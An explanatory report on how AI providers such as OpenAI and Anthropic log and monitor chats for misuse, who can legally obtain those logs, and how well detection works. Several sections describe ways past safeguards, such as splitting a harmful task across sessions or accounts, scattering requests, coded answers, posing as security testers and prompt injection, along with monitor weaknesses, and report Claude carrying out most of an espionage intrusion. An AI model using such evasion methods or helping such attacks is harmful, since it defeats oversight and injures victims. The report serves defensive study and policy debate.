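# AI Providers' Monitoring for Misuse and the Trust of Users Worldwide

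## What do AI providers record, and who can obtain the records?

An AI provider is a company that runs AI models on its own computers and lets people use them over the internet. Two of the largest are the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both practise misuse monitoring, which means using software and human reviewers to look for fraud, hacking, espionage and other harm in records of what users typed and what the models answered. The same records can also be useful to detectives, intelligence agencies and the opposing side in a lawsuit.

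Distrust of American technology companies predates AI chatbots. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about American surveillance, and customers abroad began to ask what their email and cloud providers were handing over to the US government. People now ask the same about AI providers. The answer depends on the companies' own terms and on US law.

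### From the keyboard to the log

When a woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT about a dispute with her employer, her browser encrypts the question before sending it. OpenAI's servers then decrypt it, because most commercial AI systems work on unencrypted text, according to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025). The model writes an answer, and classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of harm, may check both the question and the answer. Afterwards OpenAI holds the question, the answer and any scores. According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), it also holds her IP address, the date and time, information about her device, her approximate location, and the name and payment details on her account.

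How long a provider keeps prompts and outputs before deleting them, called the retention window, depends on the kind of account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists the periods for ChatGPT, and an OpenAI guide for developers lists those for the programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends prompts to the model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers firms.

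| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Business | Until a user deletes the chat or the workspace's own retention rule removes it | Until the customer deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
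| API | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days, longer for some features such as file storage |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or outputs in the abuse logs, with exceptions | None, by agreement, except on the most capable models |
| Content that breaks the rules | Longer, with no published limit | Prompts and outputs up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |

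At Anthropic, an automated flag is enough to start the two-year period in the last row, so a harmless chat flagged by mistake is kept about as long as one that broke the rules. The company may keep the scores for five years longer than the text, so it can end up with a high danger score and no conversation to check it against. OpenAI gives no figure. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to keep content from banned accounts for as long as it needs to protect its services, and the developer guide allows it to keep API logs beyond 30 days where that is "reasonably necessary" to protect the service or anyone else from harm. Users can also extend the period unintentionally by rating a response, because Anthropic keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years.

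Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request, but it has exceptions. OpenAI grants ZDR only to approved API customers, and the arrangement does not cover some features, such as stored conversations and files. The company scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review regardless of the contract. It may also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic went further in June 2026 and began requiring customers to accept 30 days of log retention to use its strongest models, as set out in its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

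### The readers inside and outside the company

Software scans far more of this material than people read. Anthropic's rules for its strongest models bar employees from opening a business customer's retained conversations unless a system has flagged potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers may look, using tools that block copying, and a log they cannot alter records each visit. OpenAI offers some API customers a similar arrangement in which it keeps encrypted logs and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". These controls restrain curious or careless staff but do little against a court order, since OpenAI's wording explicitly allows review when the law requires it.

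When someone uses ChatGPT at work, the person most likely to read their conversations is their employer. OpenAI's privacy policies let the administrators of a business account see its users' content. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in May 2026 that workspace administrators could now view, export and delete any conversation in the workspace and decide how long to keep it.

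Thieves can obtain records that a provider fails to secure. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chats in plain text. Deleting records soon after they are made limits how much a thief can take.

Civil litigants can obtain users' chats through the courts. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal court in May 2025 ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that users were angry to learn their deleted chats still existed. It also quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, who thought paying API customers might well move to providers whose retention promises a court had not overridden. The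 general duty to preserve ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations from users who were not parties to the case.

### How American authorities obtain user data

Lawyers distinguish compelled disclosure, where a legal order requires the company to hand over data, from voluntary disclosure, where the company chooses to. The two most common orders are the subpoena and the warrant. A subpoena is a written demand for records, which prosecutors, grand juries and some agencies can issue without a judge's approval. To get a warrant, the police must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

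OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires at least a subpoena before the company releases account information, and a warrant or its equivalent before it releases content, including prompts and answers. In a short statement, Anthropic promises to require "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, but does not commit to requiring a warrant for content. It generally refers agencies seeking a business customer's data to that customer first. Both companies promise to notify the user, except when the law forbids it, in emergencies, and in a few other cases.

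Data can be kept beyond a 30-day window. Under US law, the authorities can ask a provider to preserve an account's records while they prepare their paperwork, and OpenAI will do so for 90 days and then for another 90.

The warrant requirement for chats currently rests more on statute and company policy than on the Constitution, whose support for it is uncertain. Under the "third-party doctrine", which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, people generally lose their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches for information that they voluntarily give to a company. An appeals court limited the doctrine for email in 2010, and the Supreme Court did so for mobile-phone location data in 2018. De Mello Barreto applies the 2018 criteria to AI and finds that chats are revealing enough, and may soon be pervasive enough, to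 deserve similar protection. The Supreme Court also considered whether a company collects the data automatically and inescapably, which weakens the argument because chatbot users choose to type.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 lets a provider give data to the authorities without the usual paperwork when it reasonably believes that someone faces immediate danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. OpenAI claims wider discretion in its privacy policies, under which it may share data with governments if it determines "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. This is consistent with its stricter policy on government requests only if that policy covers data that agencies ask for and the privacy policies cover data that OpenAI sends unprompted.

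In national security cases, the FBI can issue a national security letter, a demand that needs no judge's approval and usually comes with an order to keep it secret. The FBI can use it to obtain subscriber and billing records, but not the content of communications. To obtain content, the government can apply under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 to a special court that sits in secret. Under the ordinary procedure, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

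Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, does not require that showing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the process. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that describes how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The court reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. Agencies then pick individual targets without returning to the court, and direct companies to assist. Each target must be a non-American whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and the purpose must be foreign intelligence. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of such people each year.

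The statute applies to "electronic communication service providers", which include companies that store or process data for the public. Congress widened this category in 2024. A provider that stores chats very probably falls within it, but the orders are secret, so users cannot find out whether a given AI company has received one.

### The lapse of section 702 in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days, while members of both parties held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' communications, Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing*. A further extension ran to 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to pass another, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the next day the authority lapsed for the first time. Accounts of the cause differ. Sledge (2026),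 in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse of Democratic support to President Trump's choice of a loyalist housing official, Bill Pulte, to run the intelligence community temporarily. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill.

Collection continued regardless, because the court had approved a new certification in March and the 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, warned that companies that refuse to comply risk large fines. According to the Brennan Center, Yahoo refused in 2008, when section 702's predecessor had lapsed, but the court held that the old directive still bound the company. Congress has since strengthened the clause on existing orders.

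By late November 2026 Congress had still not renewed the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Democratic majorities took their seats. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act quickly and predicted "a very different 702" if the matter waited for the new Congress.

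Without a renewal, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target after March. That would be a change for the woman in Lyon, whom no one could plausibly call an agent of a foreign power. But the government could also obtain her data without section 702. The Cato Institute (2026) argued before the lapse that the government would keep several other powers to collect foreign intelligence, including Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential directive that governs collection abroad and involves no court. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

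### Data abroad and people abroad

Storing her chats in France would not by itself stop US authorities from obtaining them. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Congress passed it after Microsoft spent years resisting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. OpenAI sells API customers storage in Europe, India, Japan and elsewhere, but this doesn't change who controls the data.

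European consumers contract with OpenAI Ireland, and OpenAI's request policy generally requires police from other countries, including the US, to go through Irish legal process. A US court might still find that the American parent controls the data, particularly because the Europe privacy policy allows the Irish company to share it with affiliates. The CLOUD Act also allows countries that sign an agreement with the US, as Britain and Australia have, to send their own orders directly to American companies.

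In an ordinary criminal case, a foreigner has nearly as much protection as an American. The 1986 act is not limited to citizens, and a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it covered a foreigner's emails on American servers. Police therefore need the same warrant to get a foreigner's chats from a US provider. But foreigners abroad have little protection in intelligence matters. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from a search by American agents, and section 702 lets agencies target only foreigners abroad, who need not be suspected of anything. The warrant rule that held up the 2026 renewal would protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally, but not foreigners such as the person in Lyon.

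Foreigners have one safeguard of their own, an executive order of October 2022 that a president can revoke. It told US agencies to limit their collection to what is necessary and proportionate, and gave people from approved countries, including those of the European Union, a way to complain to a special review court.

### PRISM, and the gap between belief and fact

Snowden's most famous disclosure concerned section 702. On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published slides from an NSA presentation on a programme called PRISM. The slides named nine services, among them Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Apple, and described collection "directly from the servers" of these companies. Many readers took this to mean that analysts could browse anyone's mailbox at will. The companies denied it within hours. Google and Facebook said they gave no government direct access to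 their servers, and Apple said it had never heard of PRISM.

The denials were accurate but incomplete. A US government oversight board explained in 2014 that the agencies sent each company identifiers such as email addresses, and that the company had to hand over those accounts' communications. So the NSA did not have unrestricted access to the servers, but the companies supplied their customers' messages in secret and without individual warrants. In October 2013 a further leak revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart were also copying data, without the companies' knowledge, from the private cables that linked Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States.

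Perceived intelligence access is users' belief that an intelligence agency can read what they give a provider, whether or not it can. In June 2013, users overestimated the access agencies had through PRISM and underestimated the access they had through the cables. Customers act on what they believe because the facts are secret. An AI company can truthfully deny that any agency has access to its systems while still answering orders for particular accounts, and customers have no way to tell how many.

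A provider that keeps no records can do little to recognise a criminal who spreads his work across hundreds of requests. But governments and courts can demand any records it does keep. Whether monitoring is worth that exposure depends on how much it achieves.

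## How does misuse detection work, and why does it need stored conversations?

Before ChatGPT existed, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’* that companies renting out services such as face recognition should look for signs of abuse. Some signs can be found using only metadata, which is information about a request, such as its time, size and network address. Providers already collect much of this for billing. For example, a very high rate of face-recognition requests may mean that a customer is watching a crowd.

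A chatbot company learns less from metadata, because a fraudulent email and a thank-you note can have the same length and arrive at the same hour. AI providers therefore also examine the text. Software checks each exchange as it happens, other software compares sessions and accounts, and people investigate some of what still looks suspicious.

### Checking each exchange

When a classifier's score for an exchange passes a threshold, the provider can block the answer or send the exchange for further review. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags.

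Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model answer in coded language, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing. Paid testers then tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found about 9 serious breaches per million attempts, compared with 19 for the older system, though these rates are based on only 2 and 13 breaches, respectively.

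Most independent evidence on classifiers comes from publicly available products. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built a test called BELLS from 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones covered 11 categories, from harassment to weapons. The researchers added more than 5,000 disguised versions and ran the collection through five specialised safety filters and six general-purpose language models. The only instruction they gave the general-purpose models was to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

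The general models detected harmful prompts best. GPT-4 caught about 87% of them, whether plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, an open-source filter, recognised many known disguises but caught no plainly worded harmful prompts in nine of the 11 categories. It had apparently learned what attacks look like rather than what makes a request dangerous. But the general models often answered questions they had themselves labelled harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A separate check can therefore add protection even when the checker is no more capable than the model it guards.

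For BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues tested models in January and February 2025 that are now well out of date, and they looked only at single prompts. GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which may have inflated its score. The biggest limitation is that the team had no access to the monitoring systems that companies such as Anthropic run in-house. BELLS therefore doesn't show how well the providers' own filters for Claude or ChatGPT work, and the existing figures for those filters come largely from the companies.

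This kind of classifier can use only the current conversation. It can score an exchange and discard the text without keeping a log, so a provider can run one even for customers with zero data retention.

### Reading the model's internal activations

As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that engineers train to recognise patterns in those numbers that accompany harmful content. It needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs roughly 8 billion.

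In the system Anthropic tested for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. During a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had flagged 0.38%. Testers found one serious breach of the new system in about 198,000 attempts. These results all concern weapons of mass destruction, a subject where few harmless conversations come close to the forbidden material.

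Hacking is harder to detect, because a defender and an attacker may type the same command. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI published for this problem in November 2026. The probe carries a running memory from token to token, so earlier messages affect the current score. Its developers trained it on about a million labelled chunks of conversation, each a single request, action or explanation, and tested it on 6,282 sessions in which AI agents used software tools.

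With its alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate calibration set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test. A text monitor, the general-purpose language model Kimi K3, detected 72.7% under the same limit. The probe's false positive rate on the test sessions was 5.44%, slightly above the limit.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe because its training labels and the test's answers came from the same automated labelling process, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. On isolated requests, Alfano and colleagues found that text monitors did better when false positives had to be very low. Against recorded attacks that had already beaten the model's own safeguards, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had not known about the probe and so could not adapt to it.

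Only a company that runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else has access to the activations. Like an ordinary classifier, a probe can work without stored text, and it retains information only within a single session.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor that notices a theft only after the data has gone is of limited use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, released by Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi in October 2026, introduces a benchmark that scores monitors on timing as well as detection. The benchmark contains about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts (decomposition). In others, the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email (prompt injection). For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a window that opens when the agent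 first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal.

The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups, allowing each to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Most caught between 78% and 96% of the decomposed tasks at some point, but the best set-up raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of the tasks. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps. A monitor that assessed users' requests did no better than chance at telling prompt injection from harmless work. The same monitor separated the two almost perfectly when it assessed the agent's actions instead.

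On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did no harm. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, which is right if the purpose is to decide when to interrupt an agent. A provider looking for malicious users might find the same flags useful, because a user may well try again after a refusal. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, so real traffic could give different results. The researchers warn against treating high detection scores as proof that monitors are ready to control real traffic.

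### Linking sessions and accounts

Splitting a harmful task into parts works much better across separate sessions, because a model starts each one with no knowledge of the last. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and an incendiary device, in three ways. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. They succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the parts in one prompt, 26% with the parts spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each part in its own session. These are averages, and the models varied widely. Some were no more vulnerable when the task was split.

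Better classifiers only partly solve the problem of harmful tasks split into smaller requests, because each request may be one that honest people also make. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured the difficulty using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A standard classifier scored 0.60 on prompts from these split tasks, and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of the attack.

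They then tried judging users instead of prompts. For each simulated user, the software searched 10 to 400 past queries, selected the 30 most suspicious and used a language model to judge whether they together amounted to misuse. With the larger of two models, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False positives increased when harmful queries made up only a small part of a user's history, as they would in a careful attacker's history.

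Isak and Dressman store a running tally of the attack components each user has obtained, which is smaller than a record of the user's queries. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. Phishing, for example, might need a fake login page, a persuasive email and somewhere to host the page. After each session, a language model reads the answers and marks which listed components the user has obtained. The system adds these to the user's tally and raises an alarm once the tally covers a set fraction of the components for any attack. Repeating a request adds nothing to the tally, and harmless sessions should leave it unchanged.

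On 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks and the tally caught 75.0%. A third method, which kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0%. About 95% of each method's alarms were correct, but the test set, unlike real traffic, contained roughly as many attacks as harmless histories. The tally also works only for attacks that an expert has broken down in advance.

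These methods follow a single account, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can span many. Linking accounts requires clues such as payment details, devices and network addresses, which make a provider's records more revealing about who its users are. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the accounts look unrelated, even a provider with a complete history cannot distinguish one attacker holding all the parts of a task from several customers who each wanted one part.

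### Human review and the base-rate problem

A human investigator can consider factors that a score omits, such as whether a customer is a security firm with permission to attack the system it is targeting. Anthropic says that people still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. They need the text of the conversation to do either, and under zero data retention that text no longer exists. Investigators also cannot see what a user did with an answer, or what the same person asked another company's model.

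The number of innocent people's chats that reviewers read depends mainly on how rare misuse is. The table below is illustrative and does not measure any company's traffic. It assumes 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and treats the probe's two rates as if both applied to whole sessions. It also assumes that a second automated check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

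| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the probe | 931 | About 500,000 | About 0.2% |
| Kept by the second check | About 838 | About 5,000 | About 14% |

More than 99% of the probe's flags are wrong, even though its detection rate is excellent. If *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Even if the probe caught all 1,000 harmful sessions, only 0.2% of its flags would be right, whereas halving its false positives would nearly double the share that are right.

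If people read every session still flagged after the second check, they would open about six harmless sessions for every harmful one, and would still miss 162 of the 1,000 harmful sessions. At half an hour each, the reading would take about 2,900 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A provider that kept flagged text for two years, as Anthropic may, would mostly be keeping innocent people's conversations. If misuse were ten times rarer, reviewers would still read about 5,000 harmless sessions but find only 84 harmful ones.

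Real figures could be better than those in the illustration, because the 5% limit came from deliberately difficult harmless sessions, many of them close to real hacking. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged only 0.56%. At that rate, about 560 harmless sessions would reach a reviewer instead of 5,000, and about 60% of the final flags would be right. The 93.1% is a rate per chunk. A harmful session often contains several harmful chunks, so the probe might catch a larger share of sessions.

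The assumed second check is roughly as strict as Anthropic's, which confirmed about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that Anthropic's probe sent to it. But Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the confirmed flags were correct. Their system also blocks answers automatically, so the 0.05% figure does not measure how many conversations people read.

False flags fall unevenly, on people whose honest work resembles misuse. Anthropic's researchers found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If false flags were random, the figures in the table imply that someone with 1,000 sessions a year would have about a 39% chance of a reviewer reading at least one of them. In practice, the woman in Lyon with a question about her employer would probably never trigger an alarm, while a hospital engineer who tests the hospital's own network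 for weaknesses might do so every week.

### Which harms need a history, and how long a one?

Anthropic says it keeps 30-day logs because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its three examples are sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, state-sponsored espionage, and campaigns to steal data and extort its owners. In its later announcement, Anthropic added stolen customer credentials, which it says are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

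Detecting these harms requires very different amounts of stored history. The periods below are estimates based on how each kind of detection works, because none of the studies above measured how detection varies with the number of days conversations are stored. Brown and colleagues, for example, counted queries, and a program could send 400 queries in a day while an occasional user might take a year.

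| Misuse | What gives it away | History needed |
|---|---|---|
| One request for help with a weapon | The request and the answer | None once the model has answered |
| An agent that turns to hacking during a long task | The session so far | Until the session ends |
| Hundreds of variations of one prompt | Many similar prompts close together | Probably hours or days |
| A task split across one user's sessions | The parts the user has collected | As long as the project lasts |
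| A stolen account | A break from the owner's habits | Enough normal use for comparison, perhaps weeks |
| A campaign through many accounts | Shared wording, timing or payment details | Probably weeks or months |
| Misuse that a victim reports later | The original conversation | Until the report arrives |

The case for stored logs is weak for the first two rows, which cover much of what people fear from AI, including a lone user asking for help with a biological weapon. It is much stronger for split tasks, where checking sessions one at a time missed more than half of the attacks in Isak and Dressman's test.

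It is less clear whether the provider must store the full text. Short numerical fingerprints of prompts might be enough to spot repeated variations, and metadata might reveal many stolen accounts. For split tasks, the tally did slightly better than a method that kept the actual messages. A list of components also reveals far less than a conversation if a thief or a court obtains it, but a record that someone holds three of the five parts of a phishing kit could still harm an innocent person.

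The best argument for keeping text is that false alarms are common. A reviewer with only a tally cannot tell a criminal from a teacher preparing a class on phishing, and would have to ban or clear the account without knowing which it belonged to. A provider with the text can also search its records when it learns of a new kind of attack, while a tally contains only what experts thought to list beforehand. As a compromise, a provider could keep a tally for everyone and the text of only the most suspicious messages. It would store much less, but would have to choose the messages before knowing which ones mattered. In Isak and Dressman's test, the detection rate of the method that kept messages fell from 59% to 43% when an attacker crowded the history with repeated messages.

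The argument for storing text also does not show why the period should be 30 days. Anthropic's help page does not explain why the company chose that number, and the later announcement specifies only "a meaningful period of time". Anthropic and OpenAI already kept ordinary API logs for 30 days, so the figure may come as much from convention as from measurement. A provider could test whether it needs 30 days by running its detectors on the same traffic with windows of one, seven, 30 and 90 days and counting the confirmed cases detected with each. If seven days were enough to detect nearly as many cases as 30, keeping every customer's conversations for the other 23 days would be hard to justify.

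## What has monitoring caught, and what follows when it flags someone?

No provider has published a test of that kind. The public record consists mainly of threat reports, in which the companies describe operations they found on their own systems and shut down. The companies choose which cases to publish and rarely name the victims, so outsiders can check few of the details.

### Espionage disguised as security testing

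In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each break-in into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network or trying a password. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and the operators stepped in for a few minutes at a time to approve the next stage.

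The disguise worked until the attack's persistence triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic does not say which signal came first or how long the group had been active. At its peak the group's software sent several requests a second, far faster than anyone can type, so metadata alone might have raised the alarm. But investigators could not have learned from metadata what the group was doing, or to whom. Over the next ten days they mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking.

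By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets and taken data from at least one technology company. The damage might have been worse if Claude had not sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have done more good than the bans. Those warnings are the best argument in this case for keeping conversations, because investigators need to know which networks a user attacked before they can alert the owners.

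### Fifty organisations and a month on stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, probably based in Changsha, China, targeted about 50 organisations in fields from education to energy, along with government agencies in several regions. Its members ran teams of Claude agents in parallel, some of which kept working while the members were away. The agents looked for ways into networks, built malware and searched security products for unknown flaws. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

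Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity, but does not explain how it found the group. Before the ban, the group had taken hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company and gained access to a retailer's live systems. It had also taken names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. That last theft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the group confined its hands-on intrusions to victims in China, unless automated agents carried it out. After the ban, the group still knew about any flaws it had discovered.

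Anthropic identified two of the people involved as undergraduates and knew that one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. It does not say how it learned this, though the users' conversations are a likely source. An investigator who opened an innocent person's account by mistake could learn just as much.

In other cases in the same publication, the theft happened too quickly for a later review of logs to prevent it. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. They used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

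Stolen accounts are a better reason for keeping logs. Software identifies itself to an AI provider with an API key, a secret code tied to a paying customer. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole one victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, so the activist's traffic was mixed with the owners' traffic. The activist took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions. Both periods are close to Anthropic's 30-day retention window, but they measure only how long the misuse lasted.

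Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority. To reach particular hotel guests, the group compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had published an account of the same technique in July 2026, which supports that part of Anthropic's account.

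Anthropic found almost all of this misuse on its ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation (training another model on their outputs). The company credits its safeguards against hacking for the lack of other cases. Whatever the reason, the published cases contain little direct evidence about the models for which Anthropic made 30-day logs compulsory.

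### Surveillance tools at the planning stage

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the company's best-known case of this kind, in which it banned accounts because their users appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for promotional material and project plans for a tool that would scan sites such as X, Facebook and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

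OpenAI does not explain how it found the accounts. Neither user asked ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either tool. The company may therefore have intervened before any harm, or it may have interrupted a proposal that would never have been carried out. An official who loses access to ChatGPT can write the proposal unaided or use another model. OpenAI probably benefited mainly by learning what such users were planning, which it could share with the public.

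Another user in the same set asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A journalist or historian could send the same request, so OpenAI had to consider who the user appeared to be, as well as what they typed, to treat it as part of a suspicious pattern. Mistakes in that kind of judgement are likely to affect people who study or report on authoritarian governments.

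### What do millions of bans measure?

Threat reports cover a few dozen operations at most, whereas Anthropic bans millions of accounts. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub. The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts. The last column shows reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual abuse material.

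| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned share of appeals | Reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 |

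Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year, but this doesn't show that misuse rose too. Until August 2025 the company described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Since January 2026 it has also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total may therefore include students who signed up from unsupported countries as well as spies, and Anthropic publishes no breakdown. In a separate study, it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. There may have been other bans for cyber misuse in that period, but Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in total in 2025 alone.

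The latest total averages about 63,000 bans a day, too many for people to have investigated each one at length. Many of the banned accounts may belong to the same users. A spammer whose program opens 10,000 accounts adds 10,000 to the count, while the Changsha group, with its 50 targets, might add a dozen. Some bans come after the damage is done. Measuring the harm prevented would require estimating what each user would have done without the ban, whether they would have succeeded, and whether another model would have served them just as well. Anthropic could more easily publish the number of confirmed cases by type, the time from the first harmful request to the ban, and the share of banned users who return.

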